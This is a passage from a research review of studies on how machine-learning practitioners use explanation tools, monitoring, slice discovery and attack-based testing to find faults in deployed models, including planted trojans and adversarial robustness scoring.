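The experts trusted SHAP too little. Many of them could not find out how it calculated its values, and used their own code instead. Several blamed SHAP for problems that came from the data or the model, and only two correctly distinguished these from problems with SHAP itself. In the 2020 survey, people who saw scrambled explanations blamed the model instead. In both cases, practitioners noticed a real problem but could not tell whether the model or the explanation had caused it.

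The result also fits the 2024 finding that experience doesn't stop people from taking shortcuts. Novices took theirs by believing the plot, while experts relied on their first impression. Naqvi and colleagues observed that many experts stopped consulting some of the plots once they felt they understood enough.

The scores can't show that novices are better. The gap is less than one question out of ten, and scores within each group varied so much that chance could easily produce it with 23 people. The groups also overlapped. Naqvi and colleagues set the threshold for experts at 67% on a test of AI knowledge, but seven of the 11 novices scored above it and one expert scored well below it. They classified these people by how they described their work in an interview. That is defensible, since a test can't capture practical skill, but it is slightly circular. If interviewers count people as experts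 partly because of how they describe their workflow, a later finding that experts have a more critical workflow is less surprising.

All 23 participants were between 21 and 30 years old, and half of the experts had less than a year and a half of job experience. The study therefore compares people at the start of their careers with people a little further along. It doesn't show whether a practitioner with 15 years of experience would be as dismissive of SHAP, or as easily satisfied with a first impression.

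### When two explanations conflict

Practitioners who run a second explanation tool can catch a misleading result if they know what to do when the tools disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. All worked at American technology and finance companies and used tools such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree.

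The interviewees didn't mind if two explanations gave different numbers, since the methods use different scales. They worried when the explanations listed different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One interviewee recalled that bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

The bank's model from the first section shows how easily this can happen. The methods that Krishna and colleagues compared include SHAP, the gradient (how much the score changes per unit of a feature), and the gradient multiplied by the feature's value.

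| Feature | SHAP | Gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −10 | +1 | +30 |
| Open loans | −10 | −10 | −20 |
| Pets | 0 | +8 | +8 |

Krishna and colleagues define feature agreement as the share of their top k features that two explanations have in common. SHAP's top two features are income and loans, and the gradient's are loans and pets, so their agreement at k = 2 is 1/2. SHAP and gradient × input have the same top two features, but one shows that income helped the applicant and the other shows that it hurt.

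All three columns are correct. Her income lowers her score relative to an average applicant's and raises it relative to that of someone who earns nothing. The tools can therefore disagree without any of them being wrong, but a user has to know what each one measures. Here, only the gradient ranks pets among the top two features and so draws attention to the absurd rule.

Explanation methods can disagree severely on real models. For a neural network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words. However, LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images when both used the same large patches instead of single pixels.

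To see how people choose, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 participants, roughly half of them from universities. The explanations concerned a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. When participants disagreed with one explanation in a pair, they had three main grounds for preferring the other:

- They thought one method was better in general, because of its theory or because it was newer (33%).
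- One explanation fitted their intuition better (32%).
- They considered LIME and SHAP the right tools for data in tables (23%).

Participants picked SHAP in 67% of the conflicts in which it appeared, and gradient × input in only 7%.

Choosing by intuition is the most worrying of these. Engineers use explanations partly to find where a model behaves differently from a sensible person, and they will miss those cases if they discard explanations that look strange. For example, the loan officer's view that pets are irrelevant would be a reason to prefer SHAP's zero to the gradient's 8.

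Krishna and colleagues also asked participants how they resolve conflicts in their own work. They report that 86% either used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know what to do. That is 12 of 14 people, seven with a personal rule and five with no method. The other two used some measure of how faithfully an explanation reflects the model. In the version published in 2024, Krishna and colleagues write more cautiously that practitioners "often employ ad hoc heuristics".

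The two people who measured faithfulness had the most principled approach, but it may not settle which explanation to trust. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) compares faithfulness measures on tabular data and finds that they also conflict. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) finds high levels of disagreement between counterfactual methods too, and warns that someone could pick an explanation that leaves out an awkward feature. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation tools agree more about them. That would spare practitioners the choice, but tools that agree can still be misleading.

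### Unfamiliar models and short sessions

An obvious objection to most of this evidence is that participants spent only about an hour looking at somebody else's model, with nothing at stake. The 11 data scientists in the 2020 study barely knew the census data. An engineer who had filled in the missing ages herself would probably recognise the spike at 38 at once. At work she would also have colleagues, further tests and more time. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that a longer study might reveal different behaviour.

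The objection is a good reason not to treat the numbers as rates. Seven of 11 people missed the false ages, but this does not mean that practitioners miss two thirds of such faults at work. The evidence is also weaker because it comes from a small group of researchers. Harmanpreet Kaur co-wrote the 2020, 2024 and 2026 studies, and the first two use the same census data.

Unfamiliarity with the data probably doesn't explain everything the studies found. The control group in 2024 knew the data no better than the other groups did but still got more answers right. Unfamiliarity should also make people cautious, yet the participants in 2020 were confident. Someone who doesn't know what a SHAP value measures would have the same gap in her knowledge of the tool when working on her own models. The data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed in 2022 were describing conflicts between explanations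 in their daily work.

Some practitioners have to judge unfamiliar models. For example, the risk analysts in the 2020 deployment interviews reviewed credit models that other people had trained, which is fairly close to the laboratory task. It is unclear whether engineers over-trust the tools when explaining their own models, because none of these studies included observations of that work.

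## How teams look for failures in deployed models

Researchers planted the faults in the over-trust experiments, but teams working with deployed models have to find them first. Interviews and surveys from 2018 to 2025 suggest that teams usually learn of errors from a dashboard, a colleague or a complaint, and that few search for them systematically. Practitioners who describe this work seldom mention explanation tools, and when they mention attacks, it is almost always as a security matter.

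### What makes a search systematic

Any engineer who tries a few odd inputs is searching for failures. A systematic search has four marks:

- The team states the range of inputs it will search, for example everyone who borrowed from the bank in the past three years.
- It has a rule for sampling that range, such as 200 borrowers drawn at random from each slice.
- It keeps a record of what it found, including the slices where it found nothing.
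- It repeats the search after each change to the model or the data.

If a team doesn't state the range of cases it searched, readers can't tell what "we found no problems" covers. Without a sampling rule, the measured error rate depends on which cases the engineer suspected. A record of the search helps colleagues tell whether a new complaint is a one-off. Repeating the search shows whether a fix for one group made the model worse for another.

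### From one video to 100 million frames

In the 2020 deployment interviews by Bhatt and colleagues, the data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools wanted to debug models by learning why they did badly on certain inputs. They also wanted to identify the regions of the input space where a model did worse than average, which requires a systematic search. They hoped for help with choosing features and for warnings when live data drifted away from the training data. One organisation could measure how much each feature was drifting, but could not tell whether the drifting features mattered much to the model.

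"Organization B", a company that detects facial expressions in videos of people driving, did use explanation tools. Its engineers debugged a smile detector with heatmaps, which colour each part of an image by how much it contributed to the output. This worked on very small datasets, and the engineers could also judge a sequence of heatmaps for one video. They could not do this for 100 million frames, and the company's vice president of AI said that combining heatmaps across videos gave little information.

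An average SHAP score is meaningful for the pets column in the bank's data because that column always contains pets. Averaging is a problem for pixels in a video because the same pixel can show a mouth in one frame and a window in the next. Suppose each frame has only a left and a right half, with the driver's mouth in one and a sunlit window in the other.

| | Frame 1 (mouth left, window right) | Frame 2 (window left, mouth right) | Average heatmap |
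|---|---|---|---|
| Model that relies on the mouth | Left 1, right 0 | Left 0, right 1 | Left 0.5, right 0.5 |
| Model that relies on the window | Left 0, right 1 | Left 1, right 0 | Left 0.5, right 0.5 |

The second model is useless for detecting smiles, but its average heatmap is identical to the first model's. If the camera never moved and the drivers sat still, the average would be a bit more informative, though it would probably show little more than where faces tend to be.

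Organization B considered sorting similar heatmaps into clusters and tagging each cluster with what the model was focusing on, but people would still have had to label the clusters by hand. In *Shared Interest* (2021), people instead mark the relevant features of each input, and the software scores how well the model's explanation matches those marks. The score means the same thing in every frame, so engineers can average it or sort by it. In the example, if a person had marked the mouth, the first model would get full agreement and the second would get none.

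The method revealed eight recurring patterns, including correct classifications that did not depend on the marked features. A dermatologist and a machine learning researcher tried it, and their sessions suggested that analysts find the usual methods tedious and cannot be fully confident in the results because those methods depend too much on ad hoc inspection. Marking 100 million frames would be impractical, so a company like Organization B would have to draw a sample and would need a rule for choosing it.

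### Waiting for complaints

*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with 35 practitioners from 25 teams at ten major companies, followed by a survey of 267 practitioners. It covers fairness problems, defined broadly as cases where a system performs differently for different groups in ways that people may find undesirable. Looking for these differences means comparing performance across slices of data, so the study is also evidence about how practitioners look for failures in general.

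Interviewees often said their teams looked for security risks proactively but dealt with fairness in response to particular complaints. According to one software engineer, "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". In the survey, 51% said it was very or extremely accurate that their team often discovered serious problems only after deployment. The researchers had approached some teams because the press had reported unfair behaviour in their products, so the interviews may overstate the role of public complaints. The survey is less likely to have this bias, because the researchers distributed it through contacts at more than 40 companies and through online forums.

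Some teams planned ahead. An image captioning team discussed what might go wrong and tried to build a test set around it. One of its developers said the test set revealed that the captioner often labelled female doctors as nurses. But the same developer called the team's user testing "more of a spot check" and said that nobody on a team is an expert in every type of bias. When customers complained that the system misidentified celebrities from some countries, the developer didn't know what those celebrities looked like and so couldn't easily collect more photographs of them.

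About half of the survey respondents who answered the question said their team had found possible fairness problems. Of the rest, 80% suspected their team had missed some. The researchers asked only about 70 people whether their team ran automated fairness tests, and a fifth of them said this described their team very well.

A complaint also doesn't show how common an error is. A manager working on a translation system wanted a tool that could produce a hundred more examples of a reported problem, because colleagues would then agree to fix it. Of the respondents asked about such tools, 62% thought they would be very or extremely useful. Such a tool would start from a known error, as debugging does, but then search a wider range of inputs for unreported errors.

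### Checks before release

Teams can also look for faults before users see the model. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, gave 18 practitioners a hypothetical computer vision model and asked them whether to deploy it or deal with its failures first. All had worked for at least three years as data scientists, data engineers or machine learning software engineers.

Participants had no standard procedure and decided subjectively when a model was ready. This subjectivity is partly unavoidable because no model is completely accurate, so somebody has to choose the metric, threshold and test data that separate an acceptable model from a failing one. However, participants also overlooked certain types of failure, and most did not know the research literature on debugging models. Balayn and colleagues had expected explanation methods to be among the research tools that practitioners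 used most, but found that practitioners generally did not rely on potentially relevant tools from research. One gap they want better tools to fill is testing for brittleness, the tendency of a model to fail when its input changes slightly. Attack-based diagnosis tests for this.

Practitioners may lack a common procedure partly because there is no agreed account of how people work out what a model has learned. In *What Did My AI Learn?*, Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues propose treating this work as sensemaking, in which people gradually build a mental picture of how the model behaves. They used this framework to design AIFinnity, a tool for analysing models that combine images and text, and asked ten data scientists to think aloud while using it to choose an image captioning model. Participants discovered various behaviours and also validated them, which matters because one bad caption could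 be a fluke. However, they had a tool designed for the job, which few of the practitioners in the 2023 interviews seem to have had.

### Three studies from 2025

The most detailed recent evidence concerns monitoring, the continuous observation of a model in use. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 people at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Participants described real incidents, including how each was discovered and how they found the cause.

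Six of the groups tracked statistics about their model's predictions as a general warning of problems. The most common faults were problems with data. One team took a few months to notice that a filter had been excluding a quarter of its data. On another team, a practitioner saw the number of predictions fall sharply and discovered that one feature was arriving empty.

Four groups tracked their figures separately for slices such as countries or types of customer. In one incident, the figures for every slice had shifted, but in different ways. This suggested a fault inside the system, and the cause was an outage earlier in the data pipeline.

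The groups were much less formal about judging whether outputs were correct. Five relied on people noticing that something looked wrong. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool", one practitioner said. Only two groups had turned such knowledge into automatic rules, for instance that a customer's age must be plausible or that the share of positive predictions should stay near 5%.

*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries, some of whom worked on generative AI. Most respondents (77%) monitored live systems. Of all respondents, 47% used automated monitoring, 19% monitored manually, 9% relied on user feedback and 2% used a mixture. About a quarter of those who monitored therefore did it by hand. More experienced practitioners were no more likely to automate.

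These percentages can't be taken as estimates for the whole industry, because over a third of the respondents lived in Pakistan and the researchers recruited most of the sample through social media and direct messages. Naveed and colleagues cite Zimelewicz and colleagues' 2024 survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most models in production had no monitoring. Both results can be true, because someone who monitors one important model may leave several others unmonitored.

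*An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, by Zohra and Johnson (2025), is a preliminary study of testing, debugging and repair. Of the 228 people who answered the sign-up survey, Zohra and Johnson had interviewed only four, all academic researchers, one of whom also had industry experience. The interviewees relied on print statements, manual checks of data shapes, and commercial software for tracking training. One had written scripts that saved the details of every failure in a table. The same person once noticed that a model was especially inaccurate on names associated with a particular ethnicity, and retrained it on additional data.

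| Study | How failures come to light | Explanation tools | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leest and colleagues | Prediction statistics (6 of 7 groups), informal judgement (5 of 7) | None among the 18 kinds of information that teams captured | None |
| Naveed and colleagues | Automated monitoring (47%), manual monitoring (19%), user feedback (9%) | None among the main tools; explainability got 4% of answers on priorities | Only under security |
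| Zohra and Johnson | Manual inspection, logs, the researchers' own scripts | SHAP, only in an invented example | None |

The focus groups are the best evidence that explanation tools play a small part in dealing with incidents, because the facilitators asked neutral questions, such as how an incident had surfaced, and did not prompt people to mention particular kinds of information. However, a team could use SHAP during development and have no reason to mention it. Many of the incidents also began with broken data, and an engineer can see that a column is empty without an explanation of the model.

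Model performance made up 12% of survey answers about priorities, three times the share for explainability. When respondents were asked what they wanted from future monitoring tools, explanations of problems and their causes came last of eight options, with 7%.

### Monitoring for changes and searching for errors

By the four marks, the practices in these studies differ a good deal.

| Practice | Range of inputs | Sampling rule | Record | Repeated after changes |
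|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading heatmaps (Organization B) | Errors in small datasets | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Following up complaints (Holstein and colleagues) | Whatever customers report | None | The complaint | None reported |
| Testing for suspected biases (Holstein and colleagues) | Problems the team can think of | Examples chosen to cover them | Test results | Possible with the same test set |
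| Logging failures by script (Zohra and Johnson) | Whatever the researcher runs | None reported | A table of failures | Possible with the saved cases |
| Tracking predictions (Leest and colleagues) | All live inputs | Every input | Statistics over time | Continuous |

Tracking predictions has all four marks, but it detects changes, and a model can be wrong without its predictions changing. The bank's model has favored pet owners since it went live, so the share of approved applicants looks normal and no alarm goes off. An alarm might go off if the bank advertised in a magazine for dog owners, even though the model would be no worse. Practitioners in the focus groups could easily see a statistic move, but had to ask analysts whether a holiday or a sales campaign explained it.

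To find errors that were there from the start, a team has to compare predictions with what happened. The system's own decisions often make this impossible, for example when a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Two of the focus groups got around this by not acting on the model's predictions for a small part of their traffic, so they could see what happened without its intervention. The bank could do the same by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants whom the model would reject. In two other groups, regulation or business risk ruled out such experiments.

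The two teams that held back traffic, one in financial technology and one in e-commerce, also tracked figures separately for different groups of customers. This was the closest any team in the 2025 studies came to a systematic search for errors in a live model. But they could find only errors concentrated in the groups they had chosen, and a team may not think to choose the group where its model fails.

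### Scarce data and staff

Much of the evidence suggests that small teams lack the resources for more than an ad hoc search. A few of the teams in the 2018 interviews tried to audit fairness with region-level or organisation-level demographics but quickly gave up for lack of time. One interviewee called it "a fairly intimidating research problem". In *fAIlureNotes*, Moore, Liao and Subramonyam (2023) interviewed ten user experience professionals, who also found it hard and slow to discover a model's limits proactively. Balayn and colleagues do not recommend a standard procedure, because the right process depends heavily on the application.

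Scarce data also limits what a planned search can find. Suppose the bank's model is wrong about 10% of borrowers in general but 30% of those with three or more pets. With only ten such borrowers, the engineer should expect about three errors. But a slice of ten borrowers with the ordinary 10% error rate will show three or more errors about 7% of the time, so if she checks 20 ordinary slices of this size, she should expect one or two false alarms. With 100 borrowers in each slice, 30 errors would be practically impossible at the 10% error rate.

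A good hunch is valuable when data are scarce because it reduces the number of slices to check. Gao et al. (2023), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, report that people can be better than an automatic method at finding where a model fails. With their tool, AdaVision, users found groups of images with failure rates two to three times as high as those of groups produced by automatically clustering the model's errors.

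This result supports using human judgement to decide where to look, but not dropping the rest of the method. Gao et al. used the failures that people had found to retrain the models, then checked on new images that the faults were gone. They could not have done this without a record of the failures. Keeping one takes little work, as the researcher with the logging script showed, and so does rerunning the saved cases after each change. Of the four marks, only broad sampling needs a lot of data or labour, so a shortage of either doesn't justify lacking the other three.

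Scarcity only partly explains what teams do, and at least some of the shortage came from what companies chose to pay for. In the 2025 focus groups, two of the five teams that relied on informal judgement were at banks with more than 10,000 employees, although a large bank can have a small machine learning team. The teams that Holstein and colleagues interviewed in 2018 found time to look for security risks in advance, but most of the interviewees got no reward for work on fairness, and 36% of survey respondents said that their team did not prioritise it at all.

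## Whether practitioners find hidden faults when given the tools

Practitioners may leave explanation and failure-discovery tools unused because they don't know about them or because the tools don't help much. Interviews that Balayn and colleagues published in 2023 show that practitioners generally don't rely on research tools, but they don't show whether using the tools would help. Experiments can test this, because researchers give participants the tools and check which faults they find.

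The main experiments, from 2020 to 2023, suggest that the tools are part of the problem. Heatmaps and similar explanations did little to help people who had no idea what was wrong with a model. Software that sorts a model's errors into groups worked better, so teams that never try it may benefit from it. User studies from 2025 and 2026 address somewhat different questions, and their results are mixed.

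### Suspected and unsuspected faults

Suppose an engineer at the bank suspects that the model rewards pet ownership. She can confirm this within a minute by adding two pets to the rejected applicant's form and seeing the score jump. Without that suspicion, she would have to notice the pets field among all the others, and SHAP wouldn't help because this applicant's SHAP score for pets is zero. Participants in an experiment therefore have a much easier task if they are told in advance which fault to look for.

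In most of these experiments, the researchers planted the faults by training a model on doctored data so that it learned a rule they had chosen. They then checked whether participants discovered the rule.

### Quality testers and dog breeds

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells models for recognising animals. Participants saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's labels and heatmaps of the pixels that influenced each label. They rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and gave a reason.

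One model was sound. Of the four faulty ones, one was trained on wrongly labelled photographs, one had lost part of its training, one was tested on breeds missing from its training data, and one relied on the background instead of the dog. Participants rejected the first three, but mainly because the predicted labels were wrong, which someone who knows dogs can see without a heatmap.

Heatmaps had a better chance of helping with the background fault, because in a separate computer test with birds and dogs they highlighted the background when a model relied on it. Most participants also said that the heatmap didn't highlight the part of the picture they expected. Yet some still recommended the faulty model, and its median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the type of heatmap, compared with 3 or 4 for the sound model.

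Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models from feature attributions. That seems a little harsh, since the median fell from 4 to 2 with two of the three types of heatmap. But every participant saw heatmaps, so the study can't show how much of the fall the heatmaps caused.

### Telling people what to look for

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a group that saw only the model's predictions. They also told only some participants about possible spurious signals, such as a text tag on all training images of one class. About half of the 200 participants had trained a model before.

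Besides heatmaps, the study tested a ranking of the most influential training images and a method called TCAV. TCAV measures how strongly a model responds to a concept that the user has defined, such as stripes. Participants again rated dog-breed models from 1 to 5, with these medians:

| Shown besides predictions | Not told, sound model | Not told, defective model | Told, sound model | Told, defective model |
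|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who had been warned and given TCAV rejected the defective model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these explanations can reveal a visible fault if the practitioner already knows what to look for.

The medians can also be read less favorably to TCAV. Participants who used it rated the defective model one point below the sound one whether or not they had been warned about the signals, so the warning may simply have made them more suspicious of both models. However, participants without a warning gave the defective model a median rating of 3 if they saw any kind of explanation and 4 if they saw none, and a tester who is unsure might at least ask for another check. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle either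 point.

Heatmaps miss unsuspected faults because the images an engineer opens may not contain the feature that causes the fault. The researchers also trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, after pasting a hospital tag onto the X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. They called a model defective if adding the tag to other X-rays changed the prediction to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. A heatmap can highlight the tag only on an X-ray that has it. An engineer who suspects the tag knows which X-rays to open, but one who doesn't has to come across it by luck.

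Heatmaps can also seem to confirm a wrong suspicion. The researchers scored how closely each heatmap for dog photographs with a tag matched one that highlights only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. The simplest type of heatmap scored 0.71 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for a model that ignored it, so an engineer who suspected the tag would have thought both heatmaps supported the suspicion. Removing the tag and checking whether the prediction changes would be a safer test.

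*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing on computational grounds that some explanations may be effective even when the spurious signal is unknown. But people can overlook evidence that an explanation contains. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) used a simulated user to test the census task in which Kaur and colleagues had planted false ages. The explanations contained enough information to identify the fault, although most of the data scientists had missed it. Even the simulated user needed more than a small number of cases to find it.

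### The woodpecker and the cactus

The most encouraging result for explanations comes from *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2022), which studied a much richer tool. Eighteen practitioners each had an hour with a model that recognises ten species of bird. They were told that an intern had built the model and left, and that the company wanted to know whether it was ready. The tool let them look at heatmaps, search for features the model used, compare species and see which features an expert would consider relevant.

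The researchers had planted two kinds of failure. In an explicit failure, the model misidentifies a bird. For example, every training photograph of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus, so the model could mistake another bird beside a cactus for a gila woodpecker. In an implicit failure, the model identifies the bird correctly but for a bad reason, such as recognising hooded mergansers by the water around them.

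Two thirds of participants identified bugs. The average was 3.5 bugs with a suitable correction, and experienced participants found up to seven. A bug without a suitable correction counted as half. However, participants did not think of implicit failures unless the researchers nudged them.

Tracing an explicit failure was a matter of debugging because it shows up in the error counts, but an implicit failure produces no error to start from. The bank's model has an implicit failure when it approves a pet owner who would have qualified anyway.

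The average also reflects some help from the researchers, who discussed four specific failures with every participant after letting them explore freely. Every participant had the explanations, so the study can't show how many bugs practitioners would have found from the photographs and error counts alone. Participants sometimes misread the explanations and settled on the wrong bug because it fitted what they already believed.

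Participants who knew little about computer vision tended to find fewer bugs, and those of them who found one or none didn't know where to start. But three of the most experienced participants also found one or none, because they did not want to debug by looking at the model's features.

### Faults that nobody planted

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested slice discovery algorithms, which are tools for finding systematic failures, on a model with no planted faults. The algorithms find groups of similar-looking images on which the model makes many errors, without anyone having to suspect a particular fault beforehand. A person then has to say what the images in a group have in common, for instance that they all show pizzas with broccoli that the model missed.

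The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each looked at 12 groups of 20 images and described where the model seemed to do badly. The groups came from two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, or from a random draw of the model's errors, and participants didn't know which. The researchers then collected new images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on the same kind of object in general.

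| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

These shares cover the 136 of 180 descriptions for which the researchers found enough matching images. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Still, Domino doubled the share of correct descriptions, which is the best evidence in these experiments that practitioners do worse when they neglect a tool.

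How well a description fitted the images did not help participants tell whether it was correct. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images shown were correct 60% of the time, about the same as all descriptions of the algorithms' groups (61%). Suppose a model detects 80% of giraffes overall and 80 of 100 giraffes photographed at dusk. An algorithm that groups similar errors may show the user the 20 dusk photographs the model got wrong. The user then concludes that dusk is the problem, although the model does no worse at dusk than overall.

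People also described the same images differently. Only a quarter of the algorithms' groups got the same description from all three people who looked at them. A team could use these differences by collecting several descriptions of a group and testing each on new images. The testing is essential because about one description in four was wrong even with Domino. A company that acted on a wrong description might, for example, collect thousands of photographs of giraffes at dusk that don't improve its model.

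Newer slice tools are still hard to evaluate. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that the field has no standard procedure, partly because people label the same images so differently. It reports that correcting errors on images of white, sitting teddy bears also improved accuracy on overlapping slices. This suggests the slice was useful, but doesn't measure whether a person would have described it correctly. *CB-SLICE* (2026) scores its slices by how well they match known groups of errors, which has a similar limitation. *GH-ESD* (2025) points out that statistics may miss a failure that is rare in the test data, and predicts that automatic discovery will need to be combined more closely with human reasoning.

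### Planted triggers and images made by attacks

Slice discovery needs existing images on which the model fails, whereas attacks can construct new ones. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether images made this way help people find a fault. They planted 12 trojans in a model, each linking a trigger to a wrong label. For example, the model tended to label photographs containing a fork as cicadas. Other triggers were small patches, such as a smiley, or a style applied to the whole picture, such as jellybeans.

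The researchers then used nine methods to generate images that made the model give the wrong label. Some of the methods came from research on attacks, and others visualised what parts of the network respond to. Each method's images were shown to 100 people, and another 100 people saw images from all nine methods, for a total of 1,000 participants. Participants tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

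With the best single method, people found the right answer 49% of the time. No method helped with style triggers. The most successful methods were based on attacks, which supports the idea that attacks can be used for diagnosis. The test for feature attribution methods was easier, because the images already contained the trigger and the methods only had to highlight it. Still, most of the 16 methods tested this way struggled to beat a simple program that traces edges.

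Although 49% is well above chance, the task was easier than a real search. Participants had a list that included the right answer, and the methods were given the label to attack. The model could assign 1,000 labels, so an engineer without that hint who wanted ten images for each label would have to look at 10,000 images, then work out which ones showed a fault rather than something the model ought to recognise.

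A competition the following year asked entrants to identify four new triggers without a list of options. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that two of the five entries got all four right: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two others got three right, and one got only the spoon. In the part of the competition that repeated the multiple-choice test, one entry beat the 49% record, but style triggers remained hard to identify.

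This is better evidence that people can find faults they have not seen before, although the entrants were developing the tools themselves and knew there was something to find. Both entries that found all four triggers compared the doctored model with a clean one. That works well in a competition, but the bank could not do it because it has no copy of its model that lacks only the rule about pets.

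### What planting gains and what it costs

The experiments differ in how much they told people, as well as in whether the faults were planted.

| Experiment | What people knew beforehand | Kind of search | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2020 | The model might be unfit for sale | Mostly unsuspected | Planted |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | Some knew of possible spurious signals | Both, in separate groups | Planted |
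| Balayn and colleagues, 2022 | The model might need work, with hints later | Both, one after the other | Planted |
| Johnson and colleagues, 2023 | Which images the model got wrong | Unsuspected | Natural |
| Casper and colleagues, 2023 | Eight possible triggers | Choosing between suspects | Planted |

Only the 2022 dog-breed experiment varied people's suspicion while keeping the task the same. Comparisons between the other studies are less reliable because their tools, participants and faults all differed.

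When researchers plant faults, they know what there is to find, so they can count what people miss. With natural faults, they can only check whether the faults people report are real. Domino's 73% is the share of reported weaknesses that were real, but nobody knows how many the participants failed to report. Planting also lets researchers choose a fault that ordinary accuracy figures would not reveal.

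Planted faults may be unlike accidental ones. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that models learn trojans as unusually strong associations, which may make them much easier to find than real bugs. They also chose triggers that the public would recognise, whereas a natural fault may depend on a slight blur or an odd combination of features that has no name. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) proposed a standard collection of planted faults for testing explanations, but warned that results from current evaluations might not transfer to real work.

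Planted faults are not always easier to find than natural ones. If they are easier, a tool's failure to reveal them is stronger evidence against it than success is evidence for it. But expertise would not lead anyone to suspect that a model labels forks as cicadas. Natural faults often have causes that an expert could guess. Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip fracture model that relied on the type of scanner, and a radiologist who knew which patients went to which scanner might have suspected this without any tool. Experiments with arbitrary triggers leave out this advantage, so they may underestimate how well practitioners who know their field can find faults.

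### User studies from 2025 and 2026

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) adds to the doubts about persuasive explanations. Participants judged whether a language model's answers were correct, some with an explanation and others with only the solution. The more an explanation convinced people that the answer was right, the worse they became at detecting wrong answers. They rated explanations generated independently afterwards as best at showing how the model had reached its answer. When people found an explanation unhelpful, they trusted the answer less, and most of those answers were wrong.

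*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) varied how much "trust junk" an explanation contained, meaning material that can raise people's trust without justifying it. This crowdsourced experiment is closer to the search for unsuspected faults, because it tested whether participants noticed by themselves that the model discriminated by race or gender. Trust junk led to unjustified support for such models. Neither study directly repeats the older experiments, and crowdworkers may be easier to persuade than people who build models.

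Other recent work suggests that the choice of task explains some of the poor results. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) argues that image tasks are less suitable for testing what people learn from explanations, because people's own intuitions interfere. The dog photographs are a good example. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) found that explanations added little to what people could do without them when judging whether a text was positive or negative, but that all three types tested in a deception task reliably improved people's decisions. The paper recommends first having people try a task without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they lacked.

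## Attacks used to measure model quality

In the 2023 trojan experiment, images made by attacks helped people identify planted faults. Three of the companies in the 2020 deployment interviews by Bhatt and colleagues ran similar searches on their own models. Two averaged the results into a score for comparing models, which can help a team choose a model but doesn't show what is wrong with it. The third examined individual forum posts.

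### From an altered image to a score

"Organization D" moderates images that users upload to several public platforms. Its quality assurance team measures how much a violent or adult image has to change before the detector misses it. Bhatt and colleagues write the search as

minimise d(x, x₀) + c · L(f(x), y)

Here x₀ is the original image and x the altered one. The distance d is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. L is the model's loss, a penalty that grows as its output moves away from the label y, and c is the weight of the loss relative to the distance. Minimising the sum of the distance and the weighted loss produces an attack only if y is the label an attacker wants, such as "harmless".

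The team searches with projected gradient descent, which alters the image in small steps:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sgn(∇L(f(x), y)) )

In this formula y must be the true label, because each step increases the loss. The gradient ∇L shows which way to change each pixel value to increase it. The function sgn keeps only the direction, so every value goes up or down by the same amount, α. If the result exceeds the allowed changes, Π moves it back to the nearest allowed image. The team repeats the step until the detector gets the image wrong.

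Suppose an image has 10,000 pixel values and α is 0.001. If every value keeps moving in the same direction, each step adds √(10,000 × 0.001²) = 0.1 to the distance. An image that escapes detection after 20 steps has a distance of 2.0.

Engineers on the team see the average distance over a random sample of test images. They use it to compare candidate models and successive versions of the same model, and they consider a larger average better.

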